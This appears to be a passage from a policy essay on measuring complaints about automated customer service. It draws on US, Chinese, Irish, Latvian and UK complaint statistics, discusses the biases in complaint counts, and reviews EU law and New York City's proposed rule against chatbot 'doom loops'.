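The CFPB publishes its complaints in a database, including many customers' own accounts of what happened, which researchers call narratives. Outsiders could use it to try the count that the bureau left out. Two recent studies have used the narratives for other purposes. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers 687,241 of them, from January 2022 to August 2024, a period that includes seven of the eight complaints in the table. However, it examines how much people now write with the help of language models, so it deals with AI use by the customers who complain, not by the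 companies.

*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) examines complaints that end in money for the customer. It reviews earlier studies of the database that identify recurring topics, classify complaints automatically, or predict how a company will respond and whether the customer will get relief. Other studies it covers look at fraud or the role of language models in the complaint process. None of the lines of research it describes involves counting complaints about companies' chatbots.

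The usual method for finding topics, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, groups narratives by words that tend to occur together. It could reveal a theme of chatbot trouble if enough customers used similar words for it, but the CFPB's own examples suggest that they don't. Only four of the eight contain "chatbot", and one of those uses it for what seems to be an automated phone line. The others mention a "virtual assistant", "Bots", a "chat service" or an "online chat feature". A search for "chatbot" would therefore have missed half of the bureau's examples, and a broader search for "chat" would bring in conversations with human representatives. To produce a useful count, a person or a well-tested program would need to read the narratives and decide what the customer was dealing with.

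Broader American figures are no more helpful. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Consumer Agency Report Reveals America's Top 10 Consumer Complaints* (2026) ranks the complaints that city, county and state agencies received in 2025. Car problems came first for the tenth year in a row. A list like this reflects what people bought. Few people go to an agency because of a chatbot, even when it is part of the reason the company didn't fix their problem with a car or a $35 fee. If the agency files each complaint under one heading, it will usually be the car or the fee.

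### China's figures for the first half of 2026

The numbers in the Chinese report are much larger and easy to misread. Consumer associations across China accepted 985,928 complaints between January and June 2026, 1.01% fewer than a year earlier. They resolved 567,926, or about 58%, and recovered 447 million yuan (about $66 million) for consumers. The share of complaints about services rose 5.92 percentage points to 46.76%, while the share about goods fell.

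The association also sorts complaints by the nature of the dispute. After-sales service was the largest category (26.79%), followed by contracts (22.94%), product quality (19.32%) and false advertising (9.38%). Six smaller categories, down to faulty weights and measures (0.74%), make up the rest. None of the ten categories is for automated service.

The report gives AI customer service a prominent place. After the statistics, it discusses five areas that drew many complaints, starting with AI customer service, followed by jewelry, devices for paying road tolls, second-hand trading platforms and online loans (Gao, 2026, *中消协：上半年为消费者挽回经济损失4.47亿元*). The text on AI customer service says that complaints had 有所增多 (roughly, "increased somewhat"), but it doesn't say how many there were or what period it was comparing.

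The claim grew stronger as newspapers repeated it. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) called the change "a notable increase". Economic Daily's *2026年上半年全国消协组织受理投诉情况分析显示——AI客服成消费投诉新热点* (2026) gave the 26.79% for after-sales service, then immediately said that, surprisingly, consumers' problems centered on AI promises, access to a person and inaccurate content. A reader could easily conclude that AI systems had caused most of some 264,000 after-sales complaints. The association's report gives the percentage and describes the AI problems in different parts, and doesn't connect them.

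Internet services drew 122,922 complaints, or 12.47% of the total, more than any other kind of service. A People's Daily article, *AI客服承诺不实、人工客服接入困难 中消协回应* (Qi, 2026), follows this number with AI customer service as an example of the problems. But the three cases the association chose involved a game platform, a door lock and a used car, and only the first obviously belongs under internet services. Complaints about AI customer service are probably spread across many categories, so neither 122,922 nor 264,000 is an estimate of their number or an upper limit on it.

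The breakdown is weak evidence about the trend. The association said that false advertising, prices and safety each made up a larger share of disputes than in the first half of 2025, but it didn't list after-sales service. A very large increase in complaints about unreachable human representatives would probably have raised the after-sales share. Some complaints about AI answers may have been counted as false advertising, since the association judged such answers by the law against false and misleading publicity. On this evidence, "increased somewhat" seems a fair description, and a dramatic surge seems unlikely.

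The association's account of the AI complaints also combines problems with companies' own systems and problems with outside tools. Customers' trouble in reaching a person, and promises that a company won't honor, both concern systems that the company runs. The other complaints are that general-purpose AI tools misled people about refunds on air tickets, legal claims and financial services. A customer misled by an outside chatbot about an airline's refund rules may lose just as much money, but the airline didn't write or run the software. The association treats these complaints differently, advising consumers to check an outside tool's answers with the company because such a tool generally can't make promises on the company's behalf. A count that included both kinds would overstate the failures of companies' own systems.

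The three cases are the customers' accounts, and the report doesn't give their outcomes. It does give outcomes for some complaints on other subjects. For example, a woman who had paid 1,450 yuan for silver bars that contained no silver accepted 2,900 yuan from the shopping platform. Two of the three AI cases date from the last eight days of June, so the associations may not have finished handling them.

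Economic Daily offers a possible explanation, not found in the association's report, of why customers can't get through. A Ms. Lian in Beijing had asked for a person many times without success. She looked for advice on social media, told the system that she would complain to a regulator, and reached a human representative within five seconds. The newspaper's reporters found many posts with similar tips. They suggest that companies program their systems to treat certain words as signs of risk and give those conversations higher priority.

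If so, the companies had people available and were deciding who got to speak to them. One customer's experience and a collection of social media posts can't show how common this is, and the newspaper said it had no statistics on how many people give up. But companies have a clear financial incentive. The newspaper cited a survey that put the average cost of a human representative at 3,000 yuan a month, while an AI service could cost as little as 99 yuan. The practice could also keep some complaints out of the records, because customers who reach a person by threatening to complain may then have no reason to file a complaint.

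### Counts from other official bodies

China's market regulators run a complaint line, 12315, that is separate from the consumer associations. The Pingdingshan market regulator's *2025 年上半年 12315 消费维权数据分析报告* gives a more detailed breakdown for one city in Henan province. It records 11,682 complaints in the first half of 2025, of which the regulator accepted 8,982. Product quality made up 26% of the accepted complaints, food safety 24% and after-sales service just under 12%. The after-sales share is less than half of what the consumer associations reported nationally a year later. One city can't represent the country, but the size of a category also depends partly on who takes the complaint, and people who suspect unsafe food have good reason to call the market regulator.

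Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) recorded 22,724 contacts to its helpline in the first half of 2026, according to its *Consumer helpline report H1 2026* (2026). The Southern Star (2026) reported that this was 10% more than in 2025 and that the top issues were faulty goods, pricing and contract performance. One trader, Rathwood, accounted for 737 of the contacts. The whole increase was about 2,100, so problems at one company can noticeably change the national total. The CCPC has also begun calling people back to ask what happened after they contacted the helpline, which could help show whether customers reach anyone at the company.

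Latvia had the steepest rise, with the Consumer Rights Protection Centre (2026) receiving 4,116 complaints and submissions in the first half of 2026, up from 2,732 in the same period of 2025. The Centre attributed the increase to people knowing their rights better and having easier ways to complain online. Its director also mentioned that consumers increasingly use artificial intelligence. Complaints could rise for any of these reasons even if companies treated consumers no worse than before.

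The table compares these figures with the two main accounts. The last column matters most here because the totals cover every kind of consumer problem.

| Body | Period | What it counted | Number | Reported trend | Figure for automated service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB (US) | June 2020 to Jan. 2023 | Complaints it quoted in its chatbot study | 8 | "Increasingly" about chatbots | None given |
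| Chinese consumer associations | Jan. to June 2026 | All complaints accepted | 985,928 | −1.01% | No category; AI complaints "increased somewhat" |
| Pingdingshan market regulator (China) | Jan. to June 2025 | All complaints received | 11,682 | +9.79% | Not among the largest categories |
| CCPC (Ireland) | Jan. to June 2026 | Contacts with its helpline | 22,724 | +10% | Not among the top three issues |
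| Consumer Rights Protection Centre (Latvia) | Jan. to June 2026 | Complaints and submissions | 4,116 | +50.7% | Not separated in the total |

The numbers in the table aren't comparable. A call to the Irish helpline may be only a question, while the Chinese associations counted complaints they had agreed to handle. The CFPB picked its eight because they illustrated its argument.

A complaints body's figures would be far more useful if it recorded both what each dispute was about and how the company had responded before the customer gave up on the company. Ms. Wang's complaint would then count once under door locks and once under "could not reach a person". The second label would also include customers who waited in a phone queue that nobody answered, so complaints about automated systems would need a further mark.

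Some complaint lines have begun to use automated systems themselves. *受理群众咨询 登记投诉举报 12315热线智能座席上线* (Li, 2026) describes an AI system that the market regulator in Zhengzhou, Henan, has put on its 12315 line. It works around the clock and takes calls when the queue for a person is full, and callers can switch to a person at any point. It answered more than 20,000 calls after a trial began in August, and the time between registering a complaint and sending it to the right office fell by more than 60%. The system also drafts the complaint record, which a staff member has to check before it is filed. Without that check, the system's mistakes could end up in the official statistics.

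## What complaint counts can and cannot prove

Suppose a regulator created a category for automated service and the number of complaints in it rose every year. It would be natural to conclude that automated service was doing more harm. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The share of harmed customers who complain is stable.
2. The records correctly identify the automated system as the cause.
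3. The comparison allows for growth in the use of automated systems.
4. The same problem would not have occurred with human representatives.

Complaint counts depend heavily on who complains. In an invented example, two firms each handle 1,000,000 customer sessions a year with an automated system. Some sessions hit a dead end, where the customer leaves without solving the problem or reaching a person.

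| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dead ends | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Share of those customers who complain | 1% | 3% |
| Complaints | 200 | 300 |

Firm B's sessions hit a dead end half as often as Firm A's, but Firm B draws 50% more complaints. The number of complaints is N × d × r, where N is the number of sessions, d is the share that hit a dead end, and r is the share of those that lead to a complaint. When N is equal, Firm B gets more complaints whenever its customers are more than twice as likely as Firm A's to complain about a dead end. The two columns could also describe one company in successive years, in which case complaints would rise by half while dead ends fell by half.

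### Who complains

Most research on who complains is about fraud, where investigators can sometimes identify the victims. Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) used surveys sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, and found that victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of cases. That can include the seller or a bank, and far fewer victims go to an official body. Grosz and Raval cite surveys that put the share who complain at 5%.

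People who complain are not a random sample. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) compared complaints per resident across US communities. Rates were higher in areas that were older, richer, more educated, more urban or more heavily Black, and lower in heavily Hispanic areas and those with larger households.

A high complaint rate can mean that people complain readily or that they have more to complain about. To separate these explanations, Raval's *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* compares complainants with the victims in a set of law enforcement cases. Relative to how often they were victims, people in heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain and people in heavily Hispanic areas were 36% less likely, according to figures quoted in Consumer Action's *New report* (2018).

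Heavily Black areas can therefore send more complaints per resident even though each victim there is less likely to complain. If a fraud hits 100 people in one town and 10 complain, while it hits 300 in a town of the same size and 17 complain, the second town sends more complaints even though a smaller share of its victims complain. With a 44% gap in victims' complaint rates, the same harm produces 56 complaints in one place for every 100 in another. Two places could then send equal numbers of complaints even if one suffered almost 1.8 times as much harm, which is close to the difference between the two invented firms. Chatbot users may behave differently from fraud victims, but there's no obvious reason to expect them to complain more evenly.

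Raval found evidence for explanations based on low trust and against the idea that these victims simply lacked information. A redesign of the FTC's reporting website later brought in more complaints but didn't close the gap between white and non-white consumers. An easier form may therefore do little to make the complaints more representative.

Mississippi sent the CFPB about 19 times as many complaints per resident as Vermont in 2025, or about 4 times as many when complaints about credit reports are excluded, based on state totals in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) and the 2020 census. Differences in how banks treat people are very unlikely to explain the whole 19-fold gap. The subjects of complaints also vary by area. The CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Submission Patterns Vary by Demographic Characteristics of Census Tract* (2021) found that wealthier and whiter communities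 complained more often about taking out loans and about the handling of loans that borrowers were repaying on time.

Less is known about age, language and disability. People gave their age in only 10% of the complaints the CFPB received in 2025. Its annual report has separate figures for military families and people aged 62 or over, but none for disability or language. Someone who has trouble with a voice menu because of a disability or limited English may also have trouble with a complaint form, so the records could easily miss the customers that automated systems serve worst.

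### Why the share changes over time

The share of harmed customers who complain can also change for reasons unrelated to service. Complaints about checking and savings accounts spiked in early 2025 after the CFPB announced several enforcement cases. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) received 47,300 cases in the last quarter of 2025, down 31% from 68,400 a year earlier. Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026) links the fall to new rules that charge professional representatives, who bring cases on customers' behalf, £250 for each case after their first ten in a financial year. Meanwhile, more people were contacting the ombudsman directly.

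The CFPB has made complaining harder too. Since February 4, 2026, people have had to get past warning notices and agree to statements about their eligibility before complaining about any financial product. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, calls those statements legally dubious in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*. Anyone opening an online account with the bureau must now verify a mobile phone number. If the bureau's complaint count falls in 2026, these changes will be an obvious possible reason.

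Customers may complain more just because a company uses AI. Ma and Deng (2026), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints*, found that large US companies outside finance drew more complaints when they innovated more in AI. In experiments, emphasizing a company's AI made people feel more threatened, which led to more complaints. The effect was stronger for AI in products that customers can see than for AI in internal processes. The company data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and an experiment can't show how many people would go to a regulator. Still, the findings suggest that a visible AI support agent could draw more complaints than a less visible system that provides equally bad service.

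### Complaints written with AI

Language models make it easier to complain, so a larger share of harmed customers probably do. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* estimates that 17.7% of the text in CFPB complaints was AI-assisted by August 2024, up from 15.3% a year earlier. The method's false-positive rate was about 1.5%. Growth may have slowed, or newer models' text may be harder to detect.

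In 2024, the AI-assisted share of complaints was higher in less educated areas (19.9%) than in more educated ones (17.4%). Since educated areas have tended to complain more, AI may be helping some people complain who used to stay silent. That would make the records more representative but harder to compare with earlier years. Discarding these complaints as spam would be a mistake. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* summarizes a study by Sang and Bae, which found that AI-assisted complaints were more likely to win relief.

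Mass-produced complaints are a separate problem because they can raise the count without any new harm. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 and 19 times as many as in 2019. Of these, 5.8 million (88%) were about credit reports and similar consumer reports, up from a little over 150,000 in 2019. All other complaints together grew about fourfold over the same period.

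In June 2026 the CFPB announced that it could not rely on this data to reflect actual market conditions. It blamed credit repair companies, which charge people to remove bad entries from their credit reports, as well as social media influencers and AI tools that may act on a person's behalf.

The share of complaints that are mass-produced is disputed. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a blogger's analysis of 3.8 million published complaint narratives, estimates that 43% came from templates. Mullins, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimates that 95% to 98% of credit reporting complaints come from credit repair organizations.

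Companies' responses don't support a figure that high. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud and 63,200 because an unauthorized third party was involved, together about 9% of those the CFPB sent them. Companies can't detect every template, but a template doesn't make a complaint false, since a person with a real error on a credit report may copy a letter from the internet. The three largest credit bureaus reported granting non-monetary relief, such as a correction, in 2.1 million complaints that year. Many of those complaints may have been justified, or the bureaus may have found it cheaper to delete an entry than to check it.

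British figures on AI use come from smaller samples. The Financial Ombudsman Service estimated in February 2026 that AI had contributed to as many as 35% of responses to its initial assessments. Those responses come from people whose cases are already open, so the figure doesn't show that AI increased the number of cases. AI can make cases longer, though. The ombudsman described professional representatives submitting about 200 pages in response to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

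Complaints to other bodies have also risen. The UK's Property Ombudsman received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, attributes the rise to housing reform and greater awareness of rights as well as AI. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, found a recent upsurge at the UK's main complaints services but acknowledged that direct evidence on AI's role is limited. Australia's financial complaints body received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23%, and told Capital Brief that it was seeing more use of AI (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*).

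Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for such surges in 12 countries. They screened 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a change in demand to the public's use of AI. Ten involved regulatory complaints. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release, and the researchers concluded that their method could not establish cause.

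### Whether the software was to blame

Even when a customer's account is accurate, it may not identify the automated system as the cause. The Financial Ombudsman Service reported "very few complaints" about firms' own use of AI, although about three-quarters of UK firms surveyed by the Bank of England and the financial regulator were using it. AI may cause few problems, but firms also use it where customers can't see it, for example to decide which messages to deal with first. The ombudsman warned that rigid sorting could filter out complex cases. A customer whose message was given low priority would probably complain about the delay without knowing that software had caused it.

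The CFPB's annual report is similarly ambiguous about chatbots. Its summaries of customer service complaints about credit cards and bank accounts mention representatives, hold times and transfers, but not chatbots. Chatbots may cause only a small share of the problems, or the summaries may include them in broader descriptions of bad service.

Customers can also blame the software too much. If a chatbot correctly applies a harsh refund policy, the customer may complain about the chatbot even though a human representative would have had to refuse as well.

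### Allowing for growth in use

More use produces more complaints even if the quality of service stays the same. In 2023 the CFPB cited a projection that the number of people using US banks' chatbots would grow from 98 million in 2022 to 110.9 million in 2026. If nothing else changed, that growth would increase complaints by 13%. But Gartner found that customers' use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022, which would imply no increase.

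The number of users is only a rough denominator for complaint rates. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, was handling nearly 1.5 million interactions a day by October 2022. A customer who checks her balance every morning adds 365 interactions a year with little chance of getting stuck, while one who disputes a charge may add only one. A fair comparison would divide complaints by the number of attempts to solve the same kind of problem.

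An automated system can improve while its average result gets worse. Suppose 90% of sessions are easy and 10% are hard, with dead ends in 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 1.9%. A year later, better software has cut those rates to 0.5% and 8%. But the company now uses it for more difficult work, so 40% of sessions are hard, and the overall rate rises to 3.5%. Whether customers are worse off depends on how well human representatives used to handle those hard cases.

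### Whether a person would have done better

Human service also produces plenty of complaints. The CFPB's annual report for 2025 describes complaints about rude and dismissive representatives, long holds, dropped calls, transfers to the wrong department, and wrong or conflicting information. The companies typically replied that they found no errors in how they treated the customer. Customers report most of the same problems with automated systems.

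The effect of automation is therefore the difference between the number of customers it leaves stuck and the number human representatives would have left stuck. If human representatives would have left 1.5% of Firm A's customers stuck, automation accounts for a net 5,000 of the 20,000 dead ends. If they would have left 3% stuck, automation prevented 10,000. This difference can't be calculated from complaint records alone because they cover only the service customers actually received.

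Even with better data than complaint counts, it is hard to judge whether automated service harms customers. In the Alibaba trial described earlier, customers gave lower ratings to chats that the AI agent finished alone, but they were not clearly more likely to come back for more help. Whether this counts as harm depends partly on whether harm includes an unpleasant experience or only an unsolved problem.

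### Surveys, test customers and company logs

Other methods can reach people who never complain, but the evidence they have produced so far answers only parts of the question.

| Evidence | Sample | Question | Result | Who paid or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's fraud surveys | Victims in surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 | Did they complain beyond family and friends? | Yes, in about 45% of cases | FTC |
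| Chatbot survey cited by the CFPB | Not given by the CFPB | How did using a chatbot turn out? | 80% more frustrated, 78% needed a person | Not given by the CFPB |
| Ma and Deng's experiments | 410 and 500 people recruited online | Does emphasizing a company's AI increase complaints? | Yes, through feelings of threat | Chinese public research foundations |
| Alibaba's logs | 11,069 chats from August 2024 | Did customers return within seven days? | No clear change when the agent finished alone | Alibaba ran the trial |

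A representative survey would contact people at random and ask whether they had recently tried to solve a problem with a company, how the company responded, and whether they complained. This would measure r directly. But people forget, and many can't tell whether they were chatting with software. Small samples also make it hard to compare companies. In a survey of 2,000 people, perhaps 100 would be customers of a particular bank, and if 2% of them reached a dead end, that would be two people. The chatbot survey in the table is much weaker evidence than a representative survey would be, since the CFPB didn't describe its sample or give its wording.

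Researchers can also pose as customers. They might give testers the same story about a $35 late fee, assign them at random to a bank's chatbot or its phone staff, and record who gets the fee removed. This would compare the chatbot with human service better than any complaint record could. But testers need real accounts, and they may be more persistent than ordinary customers. Studying rare failures also takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between dead-end rates of 2% and 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 sessions at each firm. If 50% of testers failed to reach a person at one firm and 30% at another, about 90 attempts at each would be enough.

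Company logs cover every session, so sample size is rarely an issue. But, like the containment rate, they don't show whether the company solved the customer's problem. The company also decides what to measure and publish, and it has an interest in the result. An outside researcher could contact a random sample of customers from the logs and ask what happened.

### What a complaint form would have to record

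To make these comparisons possible, a form would need more than a box for "chatbot". It would have to collect the following:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Each way the customer contacted the company, with dates | Shows whether the trouble began with software or with a person |
| A session number or transcript, and the company's confirmation of who or what answered | Customers often can't tell |
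| What went wrong: no way to a person, a false answer, a broken promise or an unrecognized dispute | These harms need different remedies |
| Whether the customer asked for a person, reached one, and then got the problem solved | Helps separate bad software from a policy that a person would also have applied |
| Who wrote the complaint, and whether AI or a template helped | Allows comparison with years when complaining took more effort |
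| Optional details of age, language and disability | Shows which groups are missing |

The CFPB has added categories to its complaint form to make clear that third parties must disclose their involvement, and it is building software connections for sharing complaints with companies. Companies could also use those connections to send back session records. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the UK's financial regulator to clarify what it expects of firms on record keeping and escalation, including in disputes where a customer's own AI agent deals with a company's chatbot and no human is involved.

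Companies would still have to report how many sessions they handled, by type of problem and separately for software and staff. They would also need a common definition of a dead end that an outsider could check. Otherwise, Firm A could halve its rate by changing the definition. With that data and the session numbers from the forms, a regulator could match Firm A's 200 complaints to 20,000 dead ends and Firm B's 300 to 10,000, and investigate Firm A first.

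## The duties to be reachable and to disclose that a machine is answering

A regulator that has found Firm A's 20,000 dead ends can make the company change only if a law forbids them. Three legal duties could apply, and people often confuse them. A duty to be reachable requires a company to let customers contact it quickly and effectively, whether a person or a machine answers. A duty to disclose requires it to tell customers when a machine is answering. A duty to provide a person requires it to connect customers to one. A company can meet one of these duties and break another, as some of the invented shops below do.

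| How the shop answers customers | Reachable? | Open about the machine? | Provides a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Emma", a chatbot that passes for human, solves nearly every problem | Probably | No | No |
| A labeled chatbot repeats the same menu | No | Yes | No |
| Staff answer emails after three weeks | No, too slow | Nothing to disclose | Yes, eventually |
| A labeled chatbot has a button that reaches staff within minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

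### The European duty and the Amazon case

The main EU rule on being reachable is Article 6(1)(c) of the Consumer Rights Directive, a 2011 law that covers most purchases made online or by phone. It requires the seller to give a customer its contact details before she commits to buy. The original version required the seller's phone number, fax number and email address, "where available", so that the customer could "contact the trader quickly and communicate with him efficiently". Financial services have separate rules, so the customer with the $35 late fee couldn't rely on this article even if her bank were European.

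The leading case on the original wording, C-649/17, concerned Amazon's German website in August 2014. A customer who clicked on "contact us" before finishing an order could choose between email, phone and online chat. If she chose phone, she could enter her number and have Amazon call her back. She could also open a window with Amazon's general helpline numbers, but a message there recommended the callback and warned that helpline callers would have to answer questions to prove their identity. The site gave no fax number.

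The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Amazon, arguing that the company had hidden its phone number behind too many clicks and that a callback service was no substitute. German law at the time required online sellers to state a phone number. Two courts in Cologne rejected the claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a country may require a phone number in every case, whether the words "where available" in EU law oblige a company to set up a line it doesn't have, and whether a company may offer a chat or callback service instead.

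In July 2019 the Court of Justice ruled mostly in Amazon's favor. A country could not require every online seller to give a phone number, and a seller did not have to open a phone line, a fax line or a new email address to comply. It had to give those details only if it already used them with consumers. Other means, such as chat or a callback, were acceptable only if they let the customer make contact quickly and communicate efficiently. The Court reasoned that the directive balances consumer protection against the competitiveness of businesses, and that an unconditional duty to run a phone line would be disproportionate, especially for small companies. It added that having to click several times to find a number doesn't in itself make the information unclear. The German court dismissed the federation's appeal that December.

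Online sellers must now give both a phone number and an email address, because an amendment that took effect in May 2022 dropped the fax number and the words "where available". The ruling is still often cited for the point that sellers need no phone number, but that part is out of date. Sellers must also list any other online channel they offer that lets customers keep dated written records, such as a chat with a downloadable transcript. The new text keeps the Court's condition and broadens it, requiring all of these means to let the customer contact the seller quickly and communicate with it efficiently.

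### A chatbot with no exit

Suppose a customer in Lyon buys a kettle online and it stops working after three weeks. If the shop's only contact is a chatbot, the shop breaks the amended article because it hasn't given a phone number or an email address. The case is harder if the shop also lists a phone number and an email address, but software answers all three channels and the customer has no way to reach a person.

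Nobody asked the Court in the Amazon case who or what must answer, and the article doesn't mention people. When software takes the order number and sends a new kettle within two minutes, the contact is quick and the communication is about as efficient as possible. Contact is just as quick if the software posts the same descaling instructions five times, but it's hard to call that communication efficient.

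An earlier ruling supports judging the software by whether it helps. In 2008 the Court of Justice applied the E-Commerce Directive, which uses similar words, to an online car insurer that withheld its phone number from people who hadn't yet bought a policy. They could write to it through a web form, and it replied by email within 30 to 60 minutes. The Court held that communication is effective if it provides adequate information within a time that fits the customer's needs or legitimate expectations. It doesn't have to be instant or spoken. But a customer who lost internet access after writing to the insurer could ask for a way to communicate offline. The repeated descaling instructions would fail this test because, although they arrive quickly, they don't provide adequate information.

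A German case came closer to the problem of software that answers every message. Google listed a support address on its German site, and anyone who wrote to it got an automatic reply saying that Google could not read the messages because there were so many. In 2017 a Berlin appeal court found that this did not satisfy the German version of the E-Commerce Directive's rule, because an address that accepts messages nobody will consider is not a means of communication. The decision doesn't settle whether an AI support agent would satisfy the rule, because a language model does process the message and may act on it.

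The strongest argument that the Consumer Rights Directive allows software-only service is that the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and similar services, prohibits contact channels that rely solely on automated tools. EU lawmakers evidently know how to exclude software-only service, and they did not do so in the Directive. The argument against this reading is that the Directive's phrase about efficient communication dates from 2011, when a seller that listed a phone number could hardly avoid employing someone to answer it, so lawmakers had little reason to require a person explicitly.

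Article 6 probably permits a chatbot with no way to reach a person only if the chatbot works. Most chatbots work for some customers and not for others. The article's wording, "the consumer", suggests that each customer counts, while the Court's concern for the cost to businesses suggests looking at the system as a whole. A shop can't know in advance which customers its chatbot will fail, so offering a way to reach a person is the safest way to comply, even though the article doesn't require it.

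The word "quickly" also matters when a person answers. According to CX Foundation (2026), an industry site, HP made customers who phoned for help in 2025 wait at least 15 minutes, hoping they would try its online options instead. The policy covered several European countries, including Germany, France and Italy, and HP dropped it after it became public. Such a deliberate delay would be very hard to defend under Article 6, at least for customers who had bought from HP's own online store.

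### New York City's proposed rule

The most detailed attempt in the United States to make doom loops illegal is a rule that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed on October 20, 2026. It combines the duties to be reachable and to disclose, and it pressures companies to provide a person but does not quite require them to.

*NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the proposed rule would cover any company doing business in the city, not only those based there. The rule defines an automated system as one in which technology rather than a human makes all or "substantially all" of the communication, so it includes 1990s phone menus as well as AI support agents. This definition avoids arguments about what AI is, but it leaves some doubt about mixed systems. If software writes every reply and a human representative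 only clicks "send", it isn't clear whether the software or the human is making the communication.

Under New York City's proposed rules, a company would have to tell customers clearly at the start that they aren't dealing with a human representative. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice. The automated service would also have to help customers in a reasonable and timely manner.

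The ban on doom loops is narrow. As Brinsa describes it, a company would break the rule if it promised customer service and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave them unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous answers. One wrong answer would not be enough, so this part of the rule wouldn't apply if a chatbot told a customer once that her $35 fee was correct and then connected her to someone who removed it. A company that offered no customer service might also fall outside the rule, since it wouldn't have promised any and wouldn't be running an automated system, but Article 6 of the EU directive would apply to it.

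### How the presumption would work

Under New York City's proposal, a company that runs an automated system and offers no way to reach a person would face a rebuttable presumption: the city would treat it as breaking the rule unless it could show otherwise. Because of this presumption, Brinsa does not consider the proposal a flat mandate. Some descriptions make it sound stricter. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, wrote that businesses would have to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot couldn't fulfill their requests, and Davy (2026), in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, wrote that they would have to offer a simple way to reach one.

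Suppose Firm A has no human representatives and the department opens a case. Without the presumption, the department would have to prove that the software repeatedly and unreasonably failed people, and it would have to rely on incomplete complaint records or subpoena the company's logs. With the presumption, it only has to show that customers can't reach a person. Firm A, which holds the data, then has to produce evidence that its service works. It might point out that 98% of its sessions didn't hit a dead end, and the department could answer that the other 2% were 20,000 sessions. A court might have to decide which number matters more, because a standard of "reasonable and timely" help doesn't settle the question.

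A company can avoid the presumption by offering a way out, and the standard one is the single step described earlier, such as pressing 0 to join the line for a person. If no one is available or the line is unreasonably long, the company may offer something else instead. Brinsa counts seven options:

- a callback on request, once the customer has left a message, with a stated time for the answer
- an email address
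- a number for text messages
- an online contact form
- live chat
- a number to call
- the hours when staff are on duty

These options are far from equal. A customer who leaves a message and is told that someone will call by noon tomorrow can hold the company to that, while one who is told only that the office opens at nine has to start again in the morning. The phone number could also lead to another phone menu, and the email address to software that writes its own replies. The same rule should apply to those automated systems, but a customer could still be sent from one to another at least once more before anyone noticed.

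The flexibility is justified because a corner pharmacy can't staff a phone line all night, and requiring an immediate conversation would be much more expensive for it than for a large bank. But the rule depends heavily on what counts as an unreasonably long queue. If a company cut its staff until the queue was always too long, it could offer the contact form permanently.

### What a violation would cost

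The fines Sundaram reports look small, at $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Their effect on a company's behavior would depend almost entirely on how the department counts violations.

The company in the earlier example left 1,500 customers a month without help, and human representatives to serve them would have cost $9,000 a month. If the whole automated system counted as one violation, the first fine would be less than the cost of two days of that extra staffing. If each of those customers counted as a separate violation, one month's fines would total about $5.2 million.

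In addition to fines, the department can issue subpoenas and cease-and-desist notices and, if settlement talks fail, sue in state court for an order to stop the practice and for restitution to customers, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). For a company that saves $9,000 a month by leaving people stuck, an order to change the system could well matter more than the fine.

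The same law firm explains why the city needs a specific rule. Its Consumer Protection Law bans "deceptive or unconscionable" practices, but the department can't challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has written a rule against it, which is a lengthy process. A doom loop isn't always deceptive, since a phone menu may make no false statement and still be useless. A bill introduced in the City Council on November 12, the Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention Act, would let the department challenge a practice without first writing a rule if the practice unfairly takes advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity, or leaves a gross disparity between what a consumer pays and what she gets. Some doom loops might fit that description, though the department would have to argue each case individually, without the presumption.

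### From proposal to law

The department published the proposed rule for public comment and set a hearing for November 19. The city's announcement cited new research by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers and a center at Columbia Law School, according to the group's *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Two days before the hearing, WilmerHale described the rule as proposed and advised companies to comment before it was final.

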